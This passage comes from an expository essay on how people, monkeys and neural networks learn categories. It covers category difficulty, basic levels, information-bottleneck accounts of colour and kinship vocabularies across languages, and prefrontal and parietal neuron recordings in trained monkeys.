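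Pape and colleagues explain both orders with one measure, the uncertainty about an item's category that remains after a learner has checked some of its features. They express it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss, and add up what remains after the learner has checked no features, one, two and all three. In Type II, the learner starts with one bit of uncertainty, and checking one feature doesn't reduce it. Checking shape and colour removes all of it, but checking size and one other feature removes none. The total is therefore 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 bits for a learner who picks the best pair, and on average 1 + 1 + ⅔ + 0, or about 2.67 bits, for one who picks pairs at random.

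In Type IV every feature is equally informative, so both learners have a total of about 2.31 bits. Type II should therefore be easier than Type IV for someone who can choose which features to attend to, and harder for someone who can't. The measure also correctly places the other types in both orders of difficulty. It does not explain what makes a learner selective, but practice, instructions and features that are easy to tell apart all seem likely to help.

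Smith, Minda and Washburn, in *Category learning in rhesus monkeys* (2004), found that monkeys, like people, most easily learned categories that depend on one feature and had the most trouble with those that require memorising each item. But the monkeys found categories like Type II very difficult. The four animals completed more than 300,000 trials between them, using a joystick to answer and earning food for correct answers, according to University at Buffalo's *Monkeys and Humans Form Categories in Strikingly Different Ways, New Research Shows* (2004). Smith concluded that monkeys rely on how strongly the members of a category resemble one another, while people rely on simple rules they can keep in mind.

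The contrast between the species may be less sharp. *The Learning of Exclusive-or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans*, a later study by Smith, Coutinho and Couchman, found that both monkeys and people had substantial difficulty with such categories and kept making errors. People's advantage on Type II therefore probably depends on materials and instructions that help them find a rule. Without that help, adults fall back towards a preference for resemblance, which is closer to the inborn standard Quine described.

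### Meaning and purpose

Experimenters choose shapes and colours because nobody has a reason to expect black things to be square. In ordinary life, people usually do have reasons to expect some properties to go together. Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that these reasons do more than similarity to make a concept coherent. They proposed that people's theories about how the world works determine which similarities count. For example, if a man at a party jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on, other guests may conclude that he is drunk. Few people would list "jumps into pools clothed" among the features of drunkenness, but the guests classify him as drunk because drunkenness would explain what he did.

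Lance Rips gave the argument experimental support in 1989. He asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, a size between a quarter and a pizza. They judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that pizzas vary in size and quarters don't. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman later repeated the study and found this difference only when people had to think aloud, so people may not consult such knowledge every time they classify something. Theories also can't fully explain how people categorize, since an infant needs something like Quine's inborn standard of similarity before it has any theories.

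Several experiments have kept the logical structure of a category constant and changed only what its features mean. In 1994 Murphy and Paul Allopenna taught people categories of vehicles. In one version, the features of each category fitted a theme. One category contained lightly insulated vehicles that were made in Africa and drove in jungles, while the other contained heavily insulated vehicles that drove on glaciers. A second version used features that were just as meaningful but had no common theme. People learned the themed categories much faster. The unrelated features were no easier to learn than strings of typographical symbols, so the advantage came from the connections between features rather than from familiar words alone.

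A purpose can also change which category structures are easy to learn. In 1986, William Wattenmaker and colleagues taught people about objects with properties such as being easy to grasp. An object belonged to one of the categories if it had enough of the typical properties, much as in Type IV. This structure had no advantage until the experimenters hinted that the objects might be substitutes for a hammer. People could then see each property as making an object a somewhat better hammer, and the category became easier to learn than a non-additive one, which could not be learned by adding up properties. With other themes, in which the importance of one property depended on another, people found the non-additive categories easier.

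Michael Pazzani reported a clearer reversal in 1991. He showed people photographs of someone holding a balloon. Some participants had to decide whether the picture was an "alpha", and others whether the balloon would inflate. The "alpha" group learned an "and" rule (the balloon is small and yellow) faster than an "or" rule (the person is an adult or has stretched the balloon). Earlier researchers had often found that "and" rules were easier. Feldman traced this to the size of the groups, since "and" picks out one of the four combinations of two features and "or" picks out three. But participants predicting inflation found the "or" rule easier. They already knew that adults blow harder than children and that stretching a balloon makes it easier to inflate.

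A goal invented for an experiment can also help people learn a category. In *Making Probabilistic Relational Categories Learnable*, Jung and Hummel studied categories whose members share most, but not all, of a set of relations, such as one shape being above another. People normally find these categories very hard to learn. When participants were asked which object in each picture was "winning", instead of which category the picture belonged to, they learned much more easily.

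These results could be reconciled with formula length if knowledge supplies chunks of the kind Ruthenis described. The idea of a jungle vehicle, for example, can replace a list of features, so that learning the category requires only connecting that idea to the label. On this account, people may still prefer short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on what they already know. The themed categories are also more like ordinary ones, because people can explain why their features occur together and can infer one feature from another.

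### The level that people prefer

Eleanor Rosch's experiments on everyday categories suggest that people favour groupings that let them infer a lot from membership. The same object is a piece of furniture, a chair and a kitchen chair, but people usually call it a chair. In 1976 Rosch and her colleagues asked people to list the attributes of things at each of these levels. They listed very few for furniture, many for chairs, and only slightly more for kitchen chairs. The same pattern appeared in the body movements people listed for using the objects and in how much the objects' outlines overlapped. People were also faster to confirm that a picture of a chair matched a word they had heard when the word was "chair" than when it was "furniture" or "kitchen chair". Rosch called the middle level the basic level.

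Murphy attributes the advantage to two qualities. A category is informative if people know a lot about its members, and distinctive if its members differ from those of neighbouring categories. More specific categories tend to be more informative but less distinctive. A kitchen chair is much like a dining chair, so "kitchen chair" adds little information and is harder to apply. "Furniture" is easy to tell from "vehicle" but gives little idea of what to expect. "Chair" is both fairly informative and fairly distinctive.

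Everyday words are a poor test of this explanation, because people also hear "chair" more often than "furniture" and learn it earlier. In 1982 Murphy and Edward Smith therefore taught people names for invented tools at three levels. People were again fastest at the middle level, even though they had learned all the names in the laboratory. This suggests that the categories' structure produces at least part of the advantage.

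The basic level depends on a person's expertise as well as on structure. Rosch and her colleagues had expected the basic level for living things to be that of the maple, the trout and the eagle, but for their participants it was that of the tree, the fish and the bird. James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor found in 1991 that dog and bird experts identified animals in their own field as quickly at a more specific level as at the usual basic level. For a birdwatcher, "sparrow" carries a good deal of information that "bird" doesn't, because the birdwatcher has learned to use more of the differences among the same birds that a novice sees.

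### Making and using categories for a purpose

In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou also tested people's memory for groupings they make up for an occasion, such as things to sell at a garage sale. These were much less well established in memory than categories such as "fruit" or "furniture". People were less likely to think of the members when given the category's name, or of the category when given its members. Yet they still considered some members better examples than others, and these differences were as pronounced as in ordinary categories.

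In 1985 Barsalou studied what makes something a good example of a category. For ordinary categories, resemblance to the other members mattered most. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is because it is more like other birds. For categories based on a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet, how well something served the goal predicted how good an example it was better than resemblance did. The best diet food would have no calories, even though most foods that people eat on diets have some. People can thus use the goal to judge foods they have never considered, without comparing them to other diet foods.

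Using a category can also change people's concept of it. In a 1997 study, Brian Ross taught people to diagnose two invented diseases from patients' symptoms, and then to choose a drug for each patient. All the symptoms predicted the disease equally well, but only some determined which drug was right. When Ross later asked people to diagnose a disease from a single symptom, they were more accurate with the symptoms that had mattered for treatment. They also thought of those symptoms sooner when listing the signs of each disease. A learner who tracked only how well each symptom predicted the disease would have given them all equal weight.

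Ross and Murphy found in 1999 that people group the same foods in more than one way, thinking of bacon, for example, as both a meat and a breakfast food. People tended to rely on groupings such as meat to guess what a food contained, and on groupings such as breakfast food to guess when someone would eat it. Because both kinds of category support inferences, it is hard to treat structure-based categories as real and use-based ones as makeshift, at least in everyday thinking.

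### A network trained on everyday categories

People may find some categories easier to learn because most categories they meet outside the laboratory are of that kind. Researchers cannot test this by raising a child with only Type VI categories, but they can train an artificial network on ordinary categories and then measure which kinds are hard for it to learn.

Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, used about 10,000 categorisation tasks. To create them, they prompted Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, for real-life features and categories. One task was to predict whether a food was healthy from its sodium, fat and protein content. Claude 2 then generated numerical examples for each task.

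Jagadish and colleagues trained a small network to predict the label of each example from the earlier examples in the same task. This is called meta-learning, because the network gets better at learning new categories in general. They then fixed the network's weights, so that it could learn a new category only from the labelled examples it had just received, and tested it on the six types from 1961. It learned Type I more easily than Type VI, and its results for Types II to V clustered in between, as people's do. A second network, trained on artificial tasks with uncorrelated features and simple linear boundaries, had as much difficulty with Type II as with Type VI. Its mean squared difference from the human learning curves was 0.26, compared with 0.03 for the first network.

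This result shows that a learner can acquire something like the human order from experience, without having it built in. The match is incomplete, since the network stopped improving after about 64 trials, while people kept learning for much longer. Jagadish and colleagues also adjusted how random both networks' choices were to get the best fit with people.

A more serious difficulty is that the tasks may already contain human preferences. A language model learns from what people write, so it will mostly suggest categories that people have found worth naming. To check that the tasks were realistic, Jagadish and colleagues compared them with 28 real classification datasets. In both sets, the features were correlated, a few features mattered most, and the category was only partly predictable. But people had chosen the labels in those datasets too. A follow-up, *Meta-learning ecological priors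 from large language models explains human learning* (2025), extended the method to decision making and learning how one quantity depends on another. It stresses that the generated answers are the true values for each task, not guesses at what a person would say. This answers the worry that the network was copying human responses, but people may still have influenced which categories it was given.

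Training on something other than everyday statistics can also produce the human order. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) describes a network trained on categories generated from logical formulas, with shorter formulas more likely. It also followed the human order, except that in some settings Type II was harder for it than Type III. The order of the six types is therefore not enough to determine whether people's bias comes from the statistics of the world or from a preference for short rules. Both could be true if the categories people meet usually have short descriptions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test categories that are common in everyday life but have long formulas, or rare ones that have short formulas.

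### Categories that nobody teaches

In nearly all these experiments, the experimenters had already decided which items belonged together. Learners had to discover the grouping, and feedback corrected every mistake. A student who can master Type VI in 200 trials with feedback might never divide the items that way without it, even after years of seeing such items.

Feedback also affects what people learn about a category. To sort items into A and B, a learner needs to know only what separates the two. Ell et al. review training methods, such as studying examples that are already labelled, that lead people to learn what the members of a category have in common instead. People can then apply what they have learned to new categorisation problems. Someone who has learned only what separates A from B may lack the knowledge to do this, and so may not have a full concept of either category.

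Some experiments have tested whether people can learn categories without instruction. Kloos and Sloutsky (2008) compared categories by their statistical density, which is roughly the share of variation among the items that is relevant to the category. In a dense category many features vary together, as feathers, wings and beaks do, while in a sparse one only a feature or two matters and the rest vary freely. Adults and young children readily learned dense categories from seeing examples, but they needed direct guidance for sparse ones. When people sort items freely, they often use a single feature even if the items also form clusters of several correlated features, so they may prefer structured categories but also prefer to sort with little effort.

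## Comparisons of categories across languages and cultures

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses which grouping people will learn, but nobody chose the categories of a language that way. Its words have lasted because successive generations of children learned them and found them worth using. Unrelated languages would divide up colours, relatives and plants in ways that had nothing in common if neither the brain nor the world favoured any grouping, and they would divide them identically if the world's structure and people's needs fixed every category.

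Languages differ in how they group things, but within limits. English has separate words for "hand" and "arm" and for "wood" and "tree", while some other languages use one word for each pair. Researchers have tried to measure how much languages vary and to identify what limits the variation. Vocabulary is only indirect evidence about the brain, because people have many concepts they never name. A grouping that no language has a word for may still be easy for any speaker to learn.

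### Colour

Colours shade into one another, so nothing in the light itself marks where green stops and blue starts. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued from a sample of 20 languages that colour vocabularies nevertheless follow a common pattern. But 17 of the 20 were written languages of industrial societies, which might have influenced one another. A much broader survey began in the late 1970s. Linguist-missionaries collected the colour words of 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, as Kay and Cook describe in *World Color Survey*. About 24 speakers of each language named 330 coloured chips, according to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from black to white.

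Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007), in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*, used these data to ask whether real colour vocabularies are better than similar hypothetical ones. They called a naming system well formed if colours with the same name look alike and colours with different names look different. They then shifted each language's whole pattern of names round the circle of 40 hues, which moved the boundaries but kept the number and arrangement of names the same. The real systems were generally better formed than the shifted ones.

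The shift makes a difference because colours are unevenly spaced. The most vivid yellow, for instance, is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and real boundaries tend to fit these irregularities. The measure works less well for large vocabularies. Regier and colleagues had considered systems of up to six categories, but Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, found that the measure gave poor results for eleven, the number in most industrial societies. They suggest that other criteria begin to matter as vocabularies grow.

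### Complexity against accuracy

Some languages have three main colour words and others have eleven, and both kinds serve their speakers. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, explain this as a compromise, because having more colour words lets speakers be more precise but demands more of them. They measured both sides with the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing a signal while keeping the information it carries about something else.

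In their model, a speaker sees a colour and has a slightly blurred idea of it, m, which is a set of probabilities over the colours it might have been. The speaker picks a word w with probability q(w|m), and an ideal listener works back from the word to the colours it might refer to. The complexity of the vocabulary is the information that words carry about the speaker's ideas:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

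Here p(m) is how often speakers need to convey the idea m, and q(w) is how often they use the word w. The sum runs over all ideas and words. Accuracy, I(W;U), is the information that words carry about the colour itself, U. An efficient vocabulary makes the following quantity as small as possible:

F = I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

The number β sets how much weight accuracy gets in the score. Each value of β has a best possible score, and the vocabularies that achieve these scores form a curve that no language can exceed.

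Suppose people talk about only four colours (crimson, scarlet, navy and cobalt) and mention each equally often. Someone who saw crimson is 75% sure it was crimson and 25% sure it was scarlet. People confuse scarlet with crimson, and the two blues with each other, to the same degree.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 |
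| One word for crimson and navy, one for scarlet and cobalt | 1 | 0.19 |
| A word for each colour | 2 | 1.19 |

The odd vocabulary in the third row is as complex as the red-and-blue one, but it leaves the listener knowing very little. Giving each colour its own word doubles the complexity of the red-and-blue vocabulary and adds only 0.19 bits of accuracy. Red-and-blue is the best of these four vocabularies when β is between 1 and about 5.3. Above that, a word for each colour is better.

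The odd vocabulary does badly only because people confuse crimson with scarlet and not with navy. If they remembered every colour perfectly, accuracy would equal complexity for any vocabulary, and all four would lie on the curve. So the bottleneck alone cannot favour some groupings over others, as one would expect from Watanabe's theorem. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived these confusions from a standard model of human colour vision, in which the distance between two nearby colours reflects how different they look.

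With that blur, real languages come close to the curve. The fitted values of β were only slightly above 1, in the region where an extra bit of complexity adds the most accuracy. Zaslavsky and colleagues also compared each language with 39 versions of itself shifted round the hue circle, and 93% of the languages did better than all of their shifted versions. In an earlier workshop paper, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), the same researchers reported that languages missed the best possible score by 0.18 bits on average, compared with 0.70 when complexity was measured by the number of common colour words, as in the older theory.

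They had used the naming data to estimate how often speakers need to refer to each colour, which could have made the model's fit look too good, so they tested the model on languages they had left out of the estimate.

As β rises, the best vocabulary splits its categories at definite points, in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay proposed. Dark and light separate first, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. Differences in β can therefore account for much of the variation between languages. The categories in the best vocabularies also have soft edges, and some colours have no settled name. This helps explain the island language in Papua New Guinea that Levinson described in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*, which leaves much of the colour range without a standard term. The classical theory had predicted that languages would divide up the whole range.

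### Where the boundary falls

Berinmo, another language of Papua New Guinea, has five basic colour words. It has a boundary between *nol* (roughly green) and *wor* (roughly yellow) that English lacks, and it has no boundary between green and blue. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, tested whether these differences affect more than naming. They showed people three colours and asked which two were most alike. English speakers tended to pair colours on the same side of the boundary between green and blue, while Berinmo speakers tended to pair colours on the same side of the boundary between *nol* and *wor*. The groups also differed in their memory for colours.

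In the early 1970s, Rosch studied the Dani of New Guinea, who had only two colour terms but seemed to remember colours much as English speakers do. *Colour categories in a stone-age tribe* (Davidoff, Davies and Roberson, 1999) challenged her work, concluding that results from the Berinmo do not support universal colour categories.

The results show that convention can affect more than speech. It is harder to tell how deep the effect goes, since someone who can't decide which two colours look most alike may pick two with the same name. There are also limits on where the boundaries can fall. The colours that Berinmo speakers choose as the best examples of their words are at or very near those that universalists had proposed for all languages. Roberson and colleagues also accept that languages group colours by similarity, so no language should have a word for yellow and blue that leaves out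 the green between them. Berinmo is good evidence against one fixed set of colour categories, but it does not show that people will group just any colours under one name.

### Efficient vocabularies that nobody speaks

There are evidently many efficient ways to divide up colour, so efficiency alone doesn't explain why people use the ones they do. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial systems by choosing colours at random as the centres of categories and giving nearby colours the same name. All were close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, and on average they were more efficient than real languages, perhaps partly because real speakers are inconsistent. Yet 38% of them were quite unlike any language in the World Color Survey.

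Convexity doesn't explain it either. Colour categories in real languages are convex regions of the standard colour space, as Gärdenfors's theory predicts. But Carlsson and colleagues found that their random systems were just as convex, as were systems that ignored lightness and divided the chart into vertical strips of hue. A neural network learned all of these at least as well as it learned the human systems.

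The way people pass words on may limit how languages divide up colours. In 2013 Jing Xu and colleagues taught people made-up colour words that had been assigned to colour chips at random. Each person learned the names of some chips and then named all 330, and a sample of those answers became the lessons for the next person. Learners had to guess the names of chips they hadn't studied, and their guesses gradually replaced the random pattern. Over 13 generations of learners, the vocabularies became regular and came to resemble those of real languages. This is direct evidence of a bias in human learners, because nobody told them that similar colours should have the same name and the original lessons gave them no reason to think so.

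Carlsson and colleagues ran a similar process with pairs of small neural networks. In each generation, a speaker network learned from 300 examples of its predecessor's colour naming. It then played a game with a listener network, which had to pick the colour the speaker had seen and earned more reward the closer it came. When the networks only learned from their predecessors, the vocabularies became too simple, and about 6% ended up with one word for all colours. When they only played the game, many vocabularies became more complex than any human one. When they did both, the vocabularies stayed within the human range of complexity.

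The combined process also made vocabularies more like human ones. Carlsson and colleagues started some chains with efficient systems that were unlike any real language. The average distance from the nearest real language, where 0 means identical, fell from 0.38 to 0.25 with no loss of efficiency. The process also matched most real three-word languages better than the bottleneck does. Three-word systems are the only case where the theoretically best vocabulary differs noticeably from what people speak, and the networks usually produced the kind people use. People may have settled on a slightly worse system that is easier to reach.

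In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked whether language models, which learn mainly from text, also arrive at efficient colour vocabularies. They gave 39 models the same 330 chips, mostly as numerical colour codes, and had them choose an English colour term for each. No model matched English speakers exactly. Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close, but many others, including some very large ones, used simpler systems. Two of the models that matched English poorly produced categories like those of small languages in the survey.

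A model could match English by reproducing its training text, so Imel and Zaslavsky also repeated Xu's experiment with four of the larger models. They used invented words and described the colours only as items with "features". Starting from random assignments, all four models produced efficient vocabularies within about four generations. Only Gemini 2.0 covered the full human range, from simple to complex, while the other three converged on simple systems.

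The models could still have recognised the numbers as colour codes. When the researchers used coordinates that follow human vision more closely but are rarer in text, even the best models did poorly at matching English. Gemini also did not do well with an unfamiliar set of circles given as pairs of numbers, though it developed compact categories when it saw pictures. So it isn't clear how much of the bias comes from human writing about colour. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may cover more of the range.

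### Kinship

Relatives have no colour or shape that defines them, yet every language groups them. English uses "uncle" for a mother's brother and a father's brother, while many languages have a separate word for each. In *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, Kemp and Regier (2012) compared the kin terms of 487 languages. They measured a system's simplicity by the length of the shortest set of definitions for its terms, using basic relations such as "parent of" and properties such as "female". They rated a system as more informative if its terms left less doubt about which relative the speaker meant, giving more weight to relatives whom people mention often.

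If people mention mothers' brothers and fathers' brothers equally often, the word "uncle" leaves one bit of uncertainty about which is meant. Two separate words would remove that uncertainty but require a second definition. A word for a mother's older brother and a father's younger sister would also leave one bit of uncertainty, but its definition would be much longer than "brother of a parent", so it would add complexity without being more informative. Kemp and Regier found that real kinship systems come close to the best possible balance between simplicity and informativeness, although some are simpler and others more detailed.

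However, they used English and German texts to estimate how often people mention each relative, and the need to mention particular relatives varies between cultures. Levinson (2012) pointed out that social functions and descent from earlier cultures also shape systems of kin terms. In some societies, for example, a person may marry the child of a mother's brother but not the child of a father's brother. Separate words for these cousins are useful there even if people rarely talk about either, so the categories are partly based on use.

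*On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) raises a further problem with applying the information bottleneck to kinship terms. For colour, researchers estimate the imprecision in a speaker's idea from measurements of human vision. But people don't mistake a grandmother for a nephew, and it is unclear how to estimate the corresponding imprecision for kinship. Because this imprecision determines which groupings are better than others, a poor estimate could make a naming system wrongly appear efficient or inefficient. The same caution applies to other discrete vocabularies. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the method to names for containers and animals, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists similar findings for personal pronouns and for grammatical markers of number and tense.

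### Living things

If people's categories follow the structure of the world, cultures should agree most about plants and animals, because species are clusters of the kind Boyd described, often with clear gaps between them. Berlin recorded the plant names of Tzeltal Maya speakers in southern Mexico and found that most of their basic categories corresponded closely to botanical species. James Boster later had American students sort specimens of South American birds they had never seen. The students' groups resembled both the scientific classification and the groups made by Amazonian people who lived among the birds. No one had taught the students these groupings, so they must have relied on what the birds looked like.

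*Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, by Atran, Medin and Ross, summarises anthropological findings suggesting that all societies classify animals and plants in similar ways. Cultures also seem to agree on which level of category matters most. Rosch's participants treated "tree" as the basic level, but Atran, Estin and colleagues found that both Americans and Maya favoured the level of maple and oak when drawing conclusions about living things. Americans relied somewhat more on broader categories and the Maya on narrower ones, which the researchers regarded as a secondary effect. They think people expect each kind at the maple and oak level to have a hidden essence that causes its visible properties, even if they have little experience of that kind, so city dwellers may expect this of maples without being able to recognise one.

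People who know the same trees well can sort them differently. In 1997 Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Atran compared taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers. The taxonomists and maintenance workers both grouped trees largely by form, but gave different weight to some features. The landscapers grouped them by use, such as planting along a street. All three groups lived in the same region and spoke the same language, so differences in local trees or language can't explain the results. The obvious explanation is the participants' jobs, though people who already saw trees in a certain way might also have chosen jobs that suited it.

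The researchers then asked which trees were likely to share a property. The taxonomists and maintenance workers relied on their own groupings to answer, while the landscapers apparently relied on biological relatedness, as if they knew that two trees can both suit a street without being prone to the same diseases. So the landscapers had both structure-based and use-based categories, and used whichever suited the question.

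A purpose can also change which members of a category count as good examples, without changing what belongs to the category. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how well each of 48 trees represented the category "tree". Neither group gave the highest ratings to the most average trees. Experts gave their highest ratings to tall trees that weren't weedy, while novices mostly favored familiar ones. Barsalou had found that people judge diet foods against an ideal, and these experts seem to judge trees the same way.

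### Shared ancestry and shared eyes

The 110 languages of the World Color Survey belong to 45 families, and two related languages may have similar colour words because both inherited them. The languages are therefore not fully independent, so a count such as 93% makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Haynie (2016) accounted for shared ancestry by tracing colour terms along the branches of a language family, and found broad support for the usual theory of the order in which the terms develop.

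In *The role of history in how efficient color names evolve* (2024), Colin Twomey and colleagues found that the colour words a language inherits also restrict which efficient vocabulary it will have after gaining another word. A language that adds words one at a time can reach only some of the efficient systems available to people creating a vocabulary from scratch. Two languages with equally efficient vocabularies can therefore stay different for a long time, because switching to the other's vocabulary would make neither more efficient. Convention can influence which of these systems a language uses. But common ancestry can't explain why unrelated languages often have similar colour systems.

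Human eyes explain some of those similarities. Colour words tend not to straddle the border between warm and cool colours, and *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* traces that border to the relative response of two kinds of light-sensitive cell in the retina. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) argue that efficiency doesn't depend on human biology, because their networks reached the same trade-off by playing a colour game with discrete signals. However, their networks' categories didn't always resemble human ones. The networks of Carlsson and colleagues came closer, but they received colours as coordinates in a space modelled on human vision, so their input already reflected how humans see colour.

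Berinmo and English speakers have the same kind of eyes but use different numbers of colour words. The information bottleneck describes this as a difference in β but does not explain what sets a community's β. Part of the reason is probably what people need to talk about. Ratnasingam, Piantadosi and colleagues found in *Color naming across languages reflects color use* that people communicate warm colours more precisely than cool ones in every language surveyed. They connect this with the fact that the objects people talk about tend to be warm in colour, while backgrounds tend to be cool. Vision does not explain how languages group relatives, since a mother's brother looks much like a father's brother. When unrelated languages group relatives in the same few ways, it is most likely because families everywhere have the same basic structure and people need short, informative words to talk about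 them.

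## Recordings of neural activity in monkeys and people

Researchers can record from neurons while a brain learns a category that no language has a word for. They place fine electrodes beside individual neurons and count the electrical spikes each neuron fires as an animal looks at different images. A neuron that responds only to appearance should fire at similar rates for any two images that look alike, whereas one that tracks the category should fire at very different rates for two nearly identical images on opposite sides of the category boundary.

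### Neurons that follow a trained boundary

In 2001 David Freedman, Earl Miller and colleagues reported that some neurons in monkeys respond according to a category boundary the monkeys have learned in the laboratory. *Visual Categorization and the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues, 2002) describes how the researchers used a computer to blend pictures of three cats and three dogs into thousands of intermediate images. An image counted as a cat if it was more than half cat. Two monkeys with no earlier experience of cats or dogs saw one image and, a second later, another. They earned juice by releasing a lever if both images belonged to the same category. Because they had to release the lever for two cats as well as for two dogs, a neuron that fired differently for cats and dogs could not simply have been preparing a movement.

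Over a long training period, the monkeys first matched identical pictures, and the experimenters then gradually introduced blends that were further from the originals. A monkey typically completed about 700 correct trials a day. The experimenters used about a thousand images so that the monkeys couldn't succeed by memorising them. By the end of training, the monkeys were right about 90% of the time even when an image was 60% one animal and 40% the other. The experimenters also tested them on images closer to the boundary than any in the training, and rewarded answers at random so that the monkeys couldn't learn from the test. The monkeys still classified about 65% of images correctly when only 53% of the blend came from the right animal, so they had learned an abstraction that extended to new cases.

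Freedman and colleagues recorded from 395 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain. About a quarter of them fired at different rates for cats and dogs. To check that these neurons weren't just responding to shape, the researchers compared pairs of images that were equally far apart in the blending. They measured how much a neuron's firing differed across the boundary (B) and within a category (W), and calculated an index:

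(B − W) / (B + W)

A neuron whose activity was unaffected by the category boundary would score zero. Neurons that distinguished between images scored an average of 0.16 while the monkey was remembering the first image, which means their activity differed about 1.4 times as much between categories as within a category. Some neurons scored much higher.

The researchers then retrained one monkey to sort the same images into three groups, each built around one cat and one dog, such as the cheetah and the dobermann. The monkey was correct more than 85% of the time. In 103 neurons recorded afterwards, the average score during the delay was 0.08 for the new groups and slightly below zero for the old cat and dog groups. As far as the researchers could detect, the neurons no longer reflected the old boundary between cats and dogs.

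In 2006 Freedman and John Assad found the same flexibility in a different part of the brain. They trained two monkeys to divide directions of motion, shown by moving dots, into two halves of a circle. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps to direct attention and eye movements, came to respond similarly to directions in the same half. Freedman and Assad then retrained the monkeys with the dividing line rotated 90 degrees, so that some directions 60 degrees apart that had shared a category no longer did. The neurons' responses changed to match the new categories.

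*Choice-correlated activity fluctuations underlie learning of neuronal category representation* uses these recordings to test a model of how reward could produce such neurons without the brain representing a category boundary beforehand. In the model, sensory neurons send signals through an intermediate layer to decision neurons, and reward strengthens the connections that were active before a correct choice. The decision neurons also send signals back, so the activity of some intermediate neurons rises and falls with the choice the animal is about to make. This lets reward shape those neurons more reliably. The model predicts that the neurons with the strongest category signals should also best predict the animal's choice, and the LIP recordings showed this pattern.

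The monkey experiments compared different samples of neurons before and after retraining, whereas *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization* reports on the same cells throughout learning. The cells did not respond to the images before training, but some later became clearly selective for a category. The brain also doesn't need separate neurons for every category it learns. In *Representation of Multiple, Independent Categories in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Cromer, Roy and Miller, 2010), monkeys switched between telling cats from dogs and telling sports cars from saloons, and many prefrontal neurons reflected both distinctions.

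A neuron that fires for dogs might still play no part in deciding what counts as a dog, so Freiesleben's second condition requires an intervention. Freedman's first experiments offer only a hint that the category signal affects decisions. When the monkeys made mistakes, the signal was present while the image was on the screen but disappeared during the delay. Better evidence came in 2019, when Yang Zhou and Freedman temporarily silenced part of the parietal cortex. The monkeys became worse at judging the motion of dots, especially when the dots appeared in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons cover.

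### How arbitrary these categories were

The experimenters could have put these boundaries almost anywhere, so the categories were arbitrary in the way a convention is. But they were also orderly, since each half of the circle of directions is unbroken and each group of cats and dogs is made up of neighbouring images in the space of blends. A learner with the preference for connected regions that Gärdenfors proposed could have learned all of them. The monkeys also had a use for the categories, because they needed them to earn juice. The evidence that brains form arbitrary abstractions would be stronger if monkeys learned a rule that scattered the members of a group around the circle, and then applied it to directions they hadn't seen.

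Neurons can link items that have nothing in common. In 1991 Kuniyoshi Sakai and Yasushi Miyashita sorted 24 coloured patterns into random pairs and taught monkeys the pairings. Some neurons in the temporal lobe came to respond strongly to both patterns in a pair and weakly to the others. But these links are only associations, because the twelve pairs can't be used to work out what a new pattern goes with.

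Training also leaves parts of the visual system largely unchanged. In *A Comparison of Primate Prefrontal and Inferior Temporal Cortices during Visual Categorization*, Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2003) used the cat and dog images to compare the prefrontal cortex with a visual area that sends signals to it. Neurons in the visual area responded more to how an image looked, and prefrontal neurons responded more to its category. According to *Mouse visual cortex areas represent perceptual and semantic features*, earlier primate areas that respond to motion and form show little selectivity for learned categories. A monkey can thus learn a new boundary without losing its older sense of which images look alike. This fits Quine's suggestion that learning builds on an inborn standard of similarity.

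Earlier learning can also affect how the brain handles a new category. *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history* compares monkeys doing the same categorisation task. Some had previously learned to make fine distinctions between directions of motion, while others had learned only the categories. In the first group, parietal neurons still tracked the exact direction more closely, and the monkeys relied more on fine comparisons between the two stimuli. Two brains can evidently group items the same way while encoding them differently. Freedman's first two monkeys also seem to have differed. When free to move their eyes, one tended to look towards an animal's tail and the other towards its head, though both could still classify most images with either part missing.

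### Activity patterns that are hard to produce

These experiments show that monkeys can learn new boundaries, but not whether there are patterns of neural activity they can't produce. Brain–computer interfaces allow a more direct test. *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (Simons Foundation, 2018) explains that scientists don't know the rule the brain uses to turn neural activity into a movement, such as reaching for a cup of coffee. With an interface, they write the rule themselves, so they know exactly which activity will succeed and can change the rule to see whether the animal adapts.

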